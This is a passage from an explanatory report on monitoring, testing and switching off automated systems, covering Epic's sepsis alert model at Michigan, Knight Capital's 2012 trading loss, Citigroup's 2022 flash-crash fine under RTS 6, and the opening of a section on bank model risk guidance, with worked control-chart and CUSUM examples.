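| Week beginning, in days after the first case | Patients in hospital | Patients with an alert, per day | Share | Per 500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 47 |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 47 |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 53 |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 76 |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 103 |
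| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 115 |

The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% in the week three weeks before the first case to 21% in the week three weeks after it. The share rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day would have covered only 14% of the patients who remained. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day, an increase of 43%.

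The week beginning on day 7 shows why both the share and the number of alerts are worth watching. The share had already risen to 11%, a sign that the population was changing, but staff were receiving no more alerts than in a normal week. Their workload grew only a week later.

The study did not test whether the alerts were correct, and its result is an average across hospitals. Alerts generally increased at the larger hospitals but varied more at the smaller ones.

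### Setting a numerical trigger

Suppose a hospital has 500 patients a day and 9% of them, or 45, normally have an alert. The number will vary from day to day by chance. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, call this common-cause variation and distinguish it from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change in the system. A control chart plots the daily number against a limit that it rarely crosses through common-cause variation alone.

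The usual limit is three standard deviations above the baseline. For a share *p* among *n* patients, it is

limit = *p* + 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.09 and *n* = 500, one standard deviation is 1.28 percentage points and the limit is 12.8%, or 64 patients. A share of 21%, or 105 patients, crosses the limit on the first day. A rise to 10% means only 50 patients on average. The count would then reach 65 on only about 2% of days, so the hospital would wait about 55 days for the alarm. A hospital where nothing had changed would have a false alarm about once every 500 days.

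Such a rule, applied to the 24-hospital averages, would very probably have triggered around day 14 or 15. If Michigan's alerts followed the average, the committee would have learned of the problem one to two weeks before it acted.

Pooling data makes the limit tighter. For all 24 hospitals together, with about 10,000 patients a day, the limit is 9.9%, and the week beginning on day 7 would have crossed it at 10.6%. But a problem at one small hospital may not show up in the pooled figure.

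The formula assumes that patients are independent of each other and that each day's count is independent of the day before. But patients stay for several days, so a high count on Monday makes a high count on Tuesday more likely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study of version 2, also found that 13.6% of scores reached the alert threshold in the first two hours of a hospital stay, compared with less than 3% afterwards. A busy Monday in the emergency department could therefore set off the trigger by itself. The hospital should test a proposed limit on its own records from the past year to see how often it would have set off the trigger.

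The share above a threshold is also a coarse measure, and banks compare the whole distribution of scores.

### Catching a small rise with a cumulative sum

A single-day limit ignores earlier days. If a hospital has 52 alerting patients every day for a month, that is good evidence of a change, even though no single day is unusual. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart combines this evidence by adding up the daily excess.

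To add up the excess, the hospital needs a reference value. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the standard rule, which is to place it halfway between the normal level and the level the chart should catch. Between 45 and 50 patients, that is 47.5. If *x* is today's number of patients with an alert, the running total *S* is

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + *x* − 47.5)

Suppose *S* starts at zero and the next four days bring 52, 49, 55 and 46 patients. *S* goes to 4.5, 6, 13.5 and 12. When patient numbers are at their normal level, *S* falls by an average of 2.5 a day and keeps returning to zero. It cannot go below zero, so a long quiet period cannot hide a later problem. If the average rises to 50 patients a day, *S* rises by an average of 2.5 a day until it passes a limit and the alarm sounds.

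In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) use such charts to monitor surgeons. They describe choosing the limit as balancing the average time to a false alarm, which should be long, against the average time to a true one, which should be short. The table gives approximate values for the invented hospital.

| Rule | Average days between false alarms | Average days to catch a rise to 10% |
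|---|---|---|
| CUSUM above 20 | 70 | 8 |
| CUSUM above 35 | 500 | 14 |
| CUSUM above 50 | 3,000 | 20 |
| 65 or more patients in one day | 500 | 55 |

With the limit at 35, the CUSUM chart gives about as many false alarms as the single-day limit and catches the small rise about four times as fast. It would also have caught the jump to 105 patients in one day. In the pandemic, it would have gained the hospital perhaps only a day or two, because the rise was so steep.

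No single CUSUM limit suits every hospital. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for checking whether clinical risk models treat groups of patients fairly, tried three limits on 48 simulated streams of data with drift added. At the middle limit, the chart caught the drift in 40 of them. Seven of the eight misses came from one of the three random versions of the data, and all 27 false alarms came from another. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default limit and advises each hospital to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate, then calibrate the limit on its own patients, and repeat this when the population changes.

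They also warn that average delay can make a strict limit look better than it is. If a chart never detects the drift in some streams, those streams are left out of the average instead of counting as very long delays.

### Why accuracy takes longer to measure

By midnight, a hospital can count the patients who had an alert that day, but it cannot tell how many of those alerts were correct until it knows who developed sepsis.

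The first large independent test of the model at Michigan suggests how long the hospital would have taken to notice a fall in the alarm's accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Singh and his colleagues, covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. About 22 patients a day had a first alert, and 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. If that share fell by half, the hospital would need about 150 alerted patients, or a week of data, to have an 80% chance of noticing. It would then have to wait for the diagnoses, because the study's definition of sepsis partly relied on diagnostic codes, which hospitals normally complete after discharge, and half of Michigan's sepsis patients stayed for more than 11 days. The hospital would have had its answer after about two and a half weeks, when the nurses were already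 complaining.

Treatment can also distort the result. Version 2's evaluators counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert may prompt those orders and so appear correct.

A rise in alerts is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the hospital cannot tell from the rise alone whether the model has become worse or the patients are sicker. Staff can get a rough answer within a day or two by reading the files of 50 patients who triggered alerts.

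A stable number of alerts also doesn't mean that the model works. The 2021 validation used data from before the pandemic, and the model already performed poorly. It gave alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one without it. A coin toss would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company had counted sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened.

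A control chart with a 9% baseline would have shown none of this, because it detects only departures from the usual level, and the alarm's accuracy was usually poor. Staff could not easily see the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that clinicians meet alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge accuracy across a population. Nurses can readily tell when there are too many alerts, but hardly anyone on a ward can notice the patients the alarm missed.

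Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had set the threshold too low, which produces more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Any low threshold does this, but the researchers' threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and raising it would have made the model miss even more cases.

Kamran and colleagues tested the model on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and to 0.47 when they used only scores from before a clinician had ordered any relevant test or treatment. The model had used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so much of its apparent accuracy depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

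### Version 2

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including Michigan, and it outperformed the original in all four.

| At a threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases studied | Original | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
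| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Unlike the original, version 2 also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted. By this measure, it flagged the cases it caught at Michigan a median of seven hours before clinicians acted.

Michigan had the weakest results of the four, with an AUC of 0.82 and 13% of alerted patients having sepsis. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. They made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the alarm would catch about 42% of all cases there.

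The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The system still produces many false alarms. Staff must deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours. The researchers calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

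### Missed patients and tired nurses

The 2021 validation allows a rough estimate of how many patients Michigan would put at risk by stopping the alerts in normal times. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is 7% of all sepsis patients, or about four a week. An alarm could have helped these patients. The true number is higher if some of the other patients got their antibiotics promptly because of an alert.

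To find those 183 patients, staff would have had to check 6,971, or 38 for each one found. If a check takes ten minutes, that is more than six hours of work per patient found. In an ordinary month, treating a deadly condition earlier may justify that work. In April 2020, staff had to take the time from the care of other very sick people, and the alerts were increasing.

Fatigue also makes an alarm less useful, because staff who get many false alerts learn to ignore the correct ones too. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as to the model. An alarm that staff ignore is fairly safe to switch off because it helps few patients. If Michigan's staff had responded to 13% of alerts at random, the alarm would have helped about one patient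 every two weeks instead of four a week.

The best evidence against switching off a sepsis alarm comes from alarms that staff respond to. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. At that rate, 14 deaths per 100 patients with a system would correspond to about 17 without one. The studies covered various alarms in emergency departments, and the alarms may not have caused the reduction, since hospitals often improve their sepsis care in other ways when they install one. Epic also cites a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked Epic's own model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

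On this evidence Michigan's decision was reasonable. The model was weak and its staff had no time to spare. It might have done better to send the alerts to a small team away from the busiest wards, who could have screened them before disturbing a nurse, or to silence repeats. Either change would have kept some protection. (Software can also pass only its doubtful cases to a person, but that requires scores that reliably show which cases are doubtful.)

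Stopping version 2 would be harder to justify, because it more often warns staff about patients whose sepsis they have not yet recognised. Hospitals have also come to rely on such alarms for patient care, which prevented Wong and colleagues from running both versions silently for a fair comparison. A hospital that depends on an alarm needs to practise working without it before it has to. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly argues that switching off software that blocks unsafe outputs from other clinical AI may remove a safeguard, so a hospital should verify the fallback before release.

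### How hospitals monitor and retire AI tools

Finlayson and colleagues drew up a checklist after the Michigan case. Under it, a hospital's governing committee should watch for new equipment, record systems, patient groups and diseases, and frontline staff should report when a model's output no longer fits their clinical judgment. Staff should get a reply so they know someone has read their report. For sudden events such as a pandemic, the options include temporarily switching off the model. Feng and colleagues propose a permanent hospital unit of clinicians, statisticians and IT staff that monitors models and can revise or suspend them.

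In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued *Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It asks hospitals to set up governance structures, monitor quality continuously and report safety events voluntarily, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. Hospitals should also test a tool locally before they deploy it, which would have exposed the original sepsis model's weakness. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) notes that the guidance is not binding, and *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings* (Healthcare Purchasing News) calls its recommendations high-level. CHAI (2025) describes the guidance as the first instalment of the two organisations' joint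 work, and they planned more practical playbooks for 2025 and 2026.

Several reviews from 2026 give more specific advice on stopping a system. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, temporary suspension when safety is at risk and, where warranted, a new validation before the tool is used again. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends that hospitals track accuracy, the number of alerts and how often staff override them. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* advises public health agencies to plan a system's retirement, including what happens to its data.

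The warning threshold for a sepsis alarm could be a CUSUM total above 35, which would require the committee to read 50 patient files within two days. The stop threshold could depend on what the committee finds in those files and on how many alerts nurses leave unanswered. The reviews recommend such rules but offer little evidence about how many hospitals have them. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

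Healthcare organisations have also been slow to retire the original version. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2. More than 100 were still using the original.

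## Trading algorithms: Knight Capital's loss and the rules on testing and switching off

The hospital in Michigan took three to four weeks to stop its sepsis alerts, but trading software can ruin a firm before a committee can meet. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because a program sent wrong orders for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

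### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Some of it went through SMARS, a program that received "parent" orders, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent these to stock exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS ran on eight servers.

The program had once included a function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. This did no harm for seven years because no order called the function.

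In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and one technician missed the eighth server. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

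The same flag now called the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Testing the new code would not have revealed this, because the new code worked.

Knight had a chance to notice the problem before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the missing installation. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either. The first email would have been an incident trigger if Knight had required a named engineer to investigate any such message before the market opened.

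### Forty-five minutes of trading

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders. SMARS generated millions of child orders from them, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 trades for each customer order. Another part of Knight's software had registered that the customer orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing in an account for trades that the software could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a limit of $2 million. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short, which it did not own and would have to buy back. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

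But no software enforced the limit. Knight's main monitoring screen did not display limits or produce automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, returning them to the previous version. That version had worked only because no orders carried the flag. Flagged orders were now arriving, and without the new code they set off Power Peg on those servers too. If the eight servers shared the orders equally, the proportion of flagged orders that went wrong rose from one in eight to all of them. Knight could have returned safely to the old code only if it had also stopped accepting flagged orders.

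Knight could have stopped the losses by disconnecting SMARS from the market, without first diagnosing the fault. But it had no procedure for when to do so, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on this. The firm did have a system that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies if they exceeded set limits on profit and loss.

The SEC's order describes no restart condition for SMARS. As part of the settlement, Knight agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, its capital limits and its response to incidents. By then it had merged with Getco, another trading company.

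### What Rule 15c3-5 required

Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010 to prevent such failures. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders exceeding the firm's preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also block orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. Each firm must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

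Knight had controls at earlier points in the workflow but too few at the last point before orders reached the market. No control compared the child orders leaving SMARS with the parent orders entering it. This comparison would have caught the fault whatever its cause, because child orders should never add up to more shares than their parent order.

Knight had concluded that it complied, but its compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The Australian employment department made a similar mistake when it tested its software against its own business rules. Knight had also learned little from a failure in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices and the firm lost almost $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item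 to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what it had lost in the market. For a firm that understood the risk, avoiding such a loss would therefore have been a much stronger reason to install the controls than avoiding the fine.

### The European rules as a procedure

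The European Union's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept its own copy after leaving the EU. Suppose a firm wants to launch an algorithm that trades the shares of 500 companies. Under RTS 6 it would proceed as follows:

1. The firm tests the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading and checks that it communicates correctly with each exchange. Someone designated by senior management authorises the launch.
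2. Before the launch, the firm sets limits on the number of shares it trades, the price, value and number of orders, the positions it may build up and the number of exchanges. It might start with ten companies on one exchange and a maximum position of €500,000.
3. Software checks every order before it leaves the firm. It blocks orders with an abnormal price, value or size, and limits the number of messages. It also counts how often a strategy has repeated itself and disables the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee switches it on again.
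4. The trader in charge and an independent risk team watch the trading in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
5. In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. RTS 6 calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so that it can cancel some orders and leave others.
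6. The firm compares its own trading records with those of the exchanges. It also prepares and annually tests a plan for running without key staff or systems, for shutting down an algorithm and for managing the positions that remain.
7. Once a year, the risk team assesses the algorithms, the controls and the firm's compliance. Internal auditors examine its report, senior management approves it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies.

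The limits in the third step would have helped Knight most. A cap on repetitions or messages can stop a runaway program even when nobody understands the fault. The first step would have helped less, because a separate test environment does not show that a live server is missing its new code. RTS 6 requires firms to review any material change to the live system beforehand and to record who made and approved it, but it does not explicitly require them to check afterwards that every server has received the change.

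The firm also chooses most of the numbers itself, so it can have every type of control on the list and still set the limits too high to be useful.

### Doubling the busiest day

The annual assessment includes a stress test in which the firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it recorded in the previous six months.

If the invented firm handled 36 million messages and 300,000 trades on its busiest day, it must test its systems with 72 million messages and 600,000 trades. Over an eight-hour day, 72 million messages average 2,500 a second, well within the capacity of a system that can process 10,000 a second. But messages arrive in bursts, and 9,000 may have arrived in the busiest second.

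| | Six-month peak | Doubled | Result with capacity for 10,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per second, averaged over the busiest day | 1,250 | 2,500 | The system copes |
| Messages in the busiest second | 9,000 | 18,000 | The queue grows by 8,000 a second |

If the doubled burst lasts ten seconds, 80,000 messages build up and the last one waits eight seconds. If the monitoring software reads from the same queue, its alerts will miss the five-second limit just when staff most need them. RTS 6 does not specify whether the peak is the highest number of messages in a day or in a second, so a careful firm would test both.

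Even the harder version only shows whether the system can handle more of its usual messages. If Knight had sent 424 orders instead of 212 through test servers with the correct code, all of them would have gone through properly. An order that is a thousand times too large still counts as one order, so doubling the volume cannot reveal the error or show that a limit is too high to stop it.

RTS 6 requires firms to stress-test their monitoring, shutdown plans and kill functionality as well as the trading software, so a thorough test would include the monitoring staff. During the test with doubled message volume, someone could introduce a faulty algorithm without telling the monitoring team, on a day when its most experienced member is off. The firm would measure how long the team takes to cancel that algorithm's orders and whether it cancels any others by mistake.

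### Citigroup and the flash crash of May 2022

On 2 May 2022 share prices in several European countries suddenly dropped for a few minutes, an event known as the Nordic flash crash. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The fall coincided with a mistaken sale by a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the American bank's trading firm in London.

Two British regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA, reports that this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

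The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account of the order. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. At 08:54 they typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

The trader checked only one figure on the screen, which normally showed the basket's value. The price feed for that figure was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and the screen showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields showed the correct value.

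At this stage, Citigroup's limits were either hard blocks, which a trader could not override, or soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. A window appeared with 711 warnings of both kinds, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks with one click. A final window showed the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value | Who could override the control |
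|---|---|---|---|
| Trader entered them | 349 | $444 billion | |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion | Not the trader |
| Trading software rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion | |
| Four automatic controls suspended them after they had started to trade | 242 | $163 billion | The monitoring desk could release them |
| Nothing suspended them | 42 | $24.6 billion | |

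By the time the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times the intended sale. The firm lost $48 million.

The algorithm itself limited the damage. It was designed to spread a sale over the day in line with normal trading volume, so it did not offer the whole $189 billion at once.

### Why the controls let the orders through

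The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, but the firm never introduced one in London, which had only a soft block at $100 million. The soft block's warning depended on market data that was missing that morning, so the message was that the basket's value "cannot be found". The missing data weakened both the trader's own check and the automatic one. Analysts can easily overlook such a shared dependence if they examine each check separately.

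Citigroup also had a hard block for orders above 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but it did not apply to orders that went through the algorithms. The FCA found that the block would have stopped the entire basket if it had applied. Another control, which suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage, suspended only eight orders that day. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

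The monitoring failed too. Within six seconds, the software produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that usually watched for them was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier. That desk, which mainly handled clients' orders, did not raise the alarm. While the market fell, its staff phoned other desks and searched the news to find out why.

A second monitoring team received only eight of 234 suspension alerts because its software filtered out the rest. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

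RTS 6 requires software to produce an alert within five seconds but requires staff only to respond "in a timely manner". A firm could therefore meet the five-second limit even if nobody acted on the alert for 14 minutes. Citigroup could have made the alerts an incident trigger. For example, if the software suspended 20 orders from one trader within a minute, a rule could require the monitoring desk to phone that trader and cancel all the trader's orders if the trader gave no explanation within another minute.

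The trader was the first to realise that the sale was wrong, when they saw an unexpected position at 09:07. Finding and cancelling the order took another three and a half minutes and several attempts. If the sale continued at its average pace, Citigroup sold about $350 million more in that time. A yearly timed drill in which traders cancel a basket might have exposed the difficulty.

Citigroup changed its limits within days. It reduced the hard block on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million on 5 May and returned the price limit to 5% the next day. On 13 May it added a $4 billion basket limit and extended its daily-volume block to the algorithms.

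A limit of $4 billion protects the market better than it protects Citigroup. The algorithm would have sold a $4 billion basket much more slowly than the $189 billion one, from which it sold $1.4 billion as the market crashed. At the same proportion of the total, it would have sold about $30 million in the first 14 minutes. But Citigroup could still sell billions of dollars too much over a day if nobody noticed.

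### Tests that covered one system at a time

The order passed through three programs, one for entering it, one for the algorithms and one for sending its pieces to exchanges. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) found that Citigroup had tested its systems separately but never the flow of orders across them.

A test of the workflow could use the same programs but send their orders to a simulated exchange. Staff would enter a basket a thousand times too large, switch off the price feed and dismiss every warning they could. They would then measure the value of the shares in the orders that reached the simulated exchange.

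In August 2020 the firm's internal auditors had also reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks, and warned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the maximum value in a system for quoting prices about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of those changes were increases.

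An incident in May 2021 resembled Knight's failure even more closely. Earlier that year Citigroup had switched off some checks in its order router because another program already ran them. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control against duplicate orders. In May the router began to send about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange discovered this at 14:27. By the time Citigroup's staff had stopped the orders at 14:45, the router had generated 1,066,493 of them. At that rate, it must have started at about 14:15.

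Citigroup's monitoring teams had seen nothing because the bug had disabled the control that should have alerted them. A lack of alerts may mean that all is well or that the control is off. A firm can tell the difference by regularly sending a deliberate duplicate through the router, with no connection to a real exchange, and checking that the control blocks it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority acknowledged that Citigroup had corrected a large majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had found, and had kept the regulator informed. An outside reviewer judged that senior staff had responded in good time after the crash. But the regulator had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, and it considered the failures more serious as a result.

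### What British and European regulators found next

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate limits on orders before they reached the market, and their self-assessments had generally improved since a similar review in 2018. Some firms tested new algorithms with very small real trades, or quickly added each new market crisis to their simulations. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor, which would help catch any that had escaped testing.

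Other firms had left parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments. Some had not defined what counted as a material change, some had not made clear who was responsible for their controls, and some ran simulations that covered too few market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations. The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and required some to confirm their progress formally.

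According to the law firm Ashurst, the press received the review badly, but many in the industry probably considered most of it reasonable. Its main limitation is that the regulator relied on documents, data requests and meetings, which may not show how well controls work in practice. On paper, for example, Citigroup had two teams watching its orders in 2022.

In response to the Nordic crash, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined firms' limits on orders in 2024. Most firms had such limits, but their practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) now describes what supervisors should expect from firms.

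Several of its points would have helped Citigroup or Knight. Traders should not be able to get around a hard block, for instance by splitting a large order. They should have to take an active step, such as re-entering the order, to dismiss a soft block, and repeated soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff. Firms should apply limits to the parent order as well as to each child order. They should also check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent, a check that would have stopped Power Peg.

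ESMA also warns about small changes that add up. RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial update, so a firm might never retest an algorithm that it changes a little at a time. Suppose a firm defines a material change as one that raises the average order size by more than 5%. If it retrains an algorithm every month and each version places orders 4% larger than the last, no single change requires a test. After ten months the orders are 48% larger. The firm can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it fully tested. On that basis, the second retraining would already require a test, because the orders would be 8% larger. (Banks face a similar problem when they recalibrate credit models.)

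The warning matters for AI partly because of retraining, which ESMA lists among the changes after which firms should consider new tests. ESMA also expects firms to cover AI in their yearly self-assessment, be able to explain how it affects an algorithm's decisions, and consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set limits on orders. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

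Explanations help a firm find out why an algorithm has changed, but hard limits are better at containing a failure that nobody predicted. A cap on order value works the same whether the order comes from a neural network or a typing error. It cannot catch a series of bad trades that are each of normal size, so the firm also needs limits on total positions and losses.

ESMA concedes that volume tests can double the number of messages more easily than the full cycle of trading, from creating an order to processing the completed trade. It asks firms for reasonable assurance that their systems would cope.

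### The cost of stopping

Kill functionality cancels only unexecuted orders. When Knight stopped, it still held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Its purchases exceeded its short sales by about $350 million, so a general fall of 1% in share prices would have cost it only about $3.5 million. The $460 million loss must therefore have come almost entirely from price movements in individual stocks. Knight had caused at least some of these itself. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Stopping sooner would have left Knight with smaller positions to close, at less distorted prices.

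Stopping an algorithm can also create a new risk. The client's trade on 2 May had left Citigroup exposed to about $1.1 billion of shares, and the trader was selling shares to offset part of that. If a firm cancels a correct sale of this kind, it remains exposed, and a 1% price fall on $1.1 billion of shares costs $11 million. So it matters that a firm can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest. As a fallback, a trader could complete the offsetting sales by hand, within a limit the firm has set in advance.

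The same comparison of costs as for the Australian cancellations also shows how long staff can investigate before they stop a system. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, *L* the loss per minute if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing, an investigation of *m* minutes is worth waiting for only when

*m* < (1 − *p*) × *C* / (*p* × *L*)

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If stopping SMARS needlessly would have cost $5 million and staff saw a 25% chance of a serious fault, they could have justified investigating for up to a minute and a half before stopping it. Once they saw billions of dollars in unexplained positions, that chance was close to 100% and they had no reason to wait.

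Switching off a trading system also affects other firms and investors. Knight's SMARS system carried about 1% or more of all trading in American listed shares, including orders from other brokers' customers, which would have had to go elsewhere. Many trading firms also continuously offer to buy and sell shares, and other investors rely on these offers. If one such firm withdraws, investors may get slightly worse prices. If several withdraw while prices are falling, prices may fall faster because fewer buyers are left.

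RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to test these arrangements every year. But a test inside one firm cannot show what would happen if its competitors shut down their algorithms at the same time. Exchanges or regulators would have to organise a joint exercise to find that out.

RTS 6 is less detailed about restarting. After too many repetitions, the system stays off until a designated employee switches it back on, but the regulation does not specify what that person has to check. A firm could require staff to identify the cause, match every position with the exchanges' records and confirm that all servers run the same code before restarting. It could then return to the low limits it used when it first launched the algorithm, so that a mistaken diagnosis would cost thousands of dollars instead of millions.

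## Bank models: validation, warning thresholds and limits on use

Knight Capital's software did its damage in 45 minutes. A faulty credit model does damage more slowly, because a borrower who gets a loan today may not stop paying until next year. The bank usually has time to respond in stages before it withdraws the model, but it can also make thousands of bad loans before anyone can prove the model is wrong.

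*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, was the main American text on managing bank models for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, replaced it with the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

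### How a bank governs a credit model

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 personal loans a month. A model predicts how likely each borrower is to default within 12 months and places the borrower in one of three bands. The bank lends to all three bands, at a different interest rate for each.

| Band | Expected share of borrowers | Predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|
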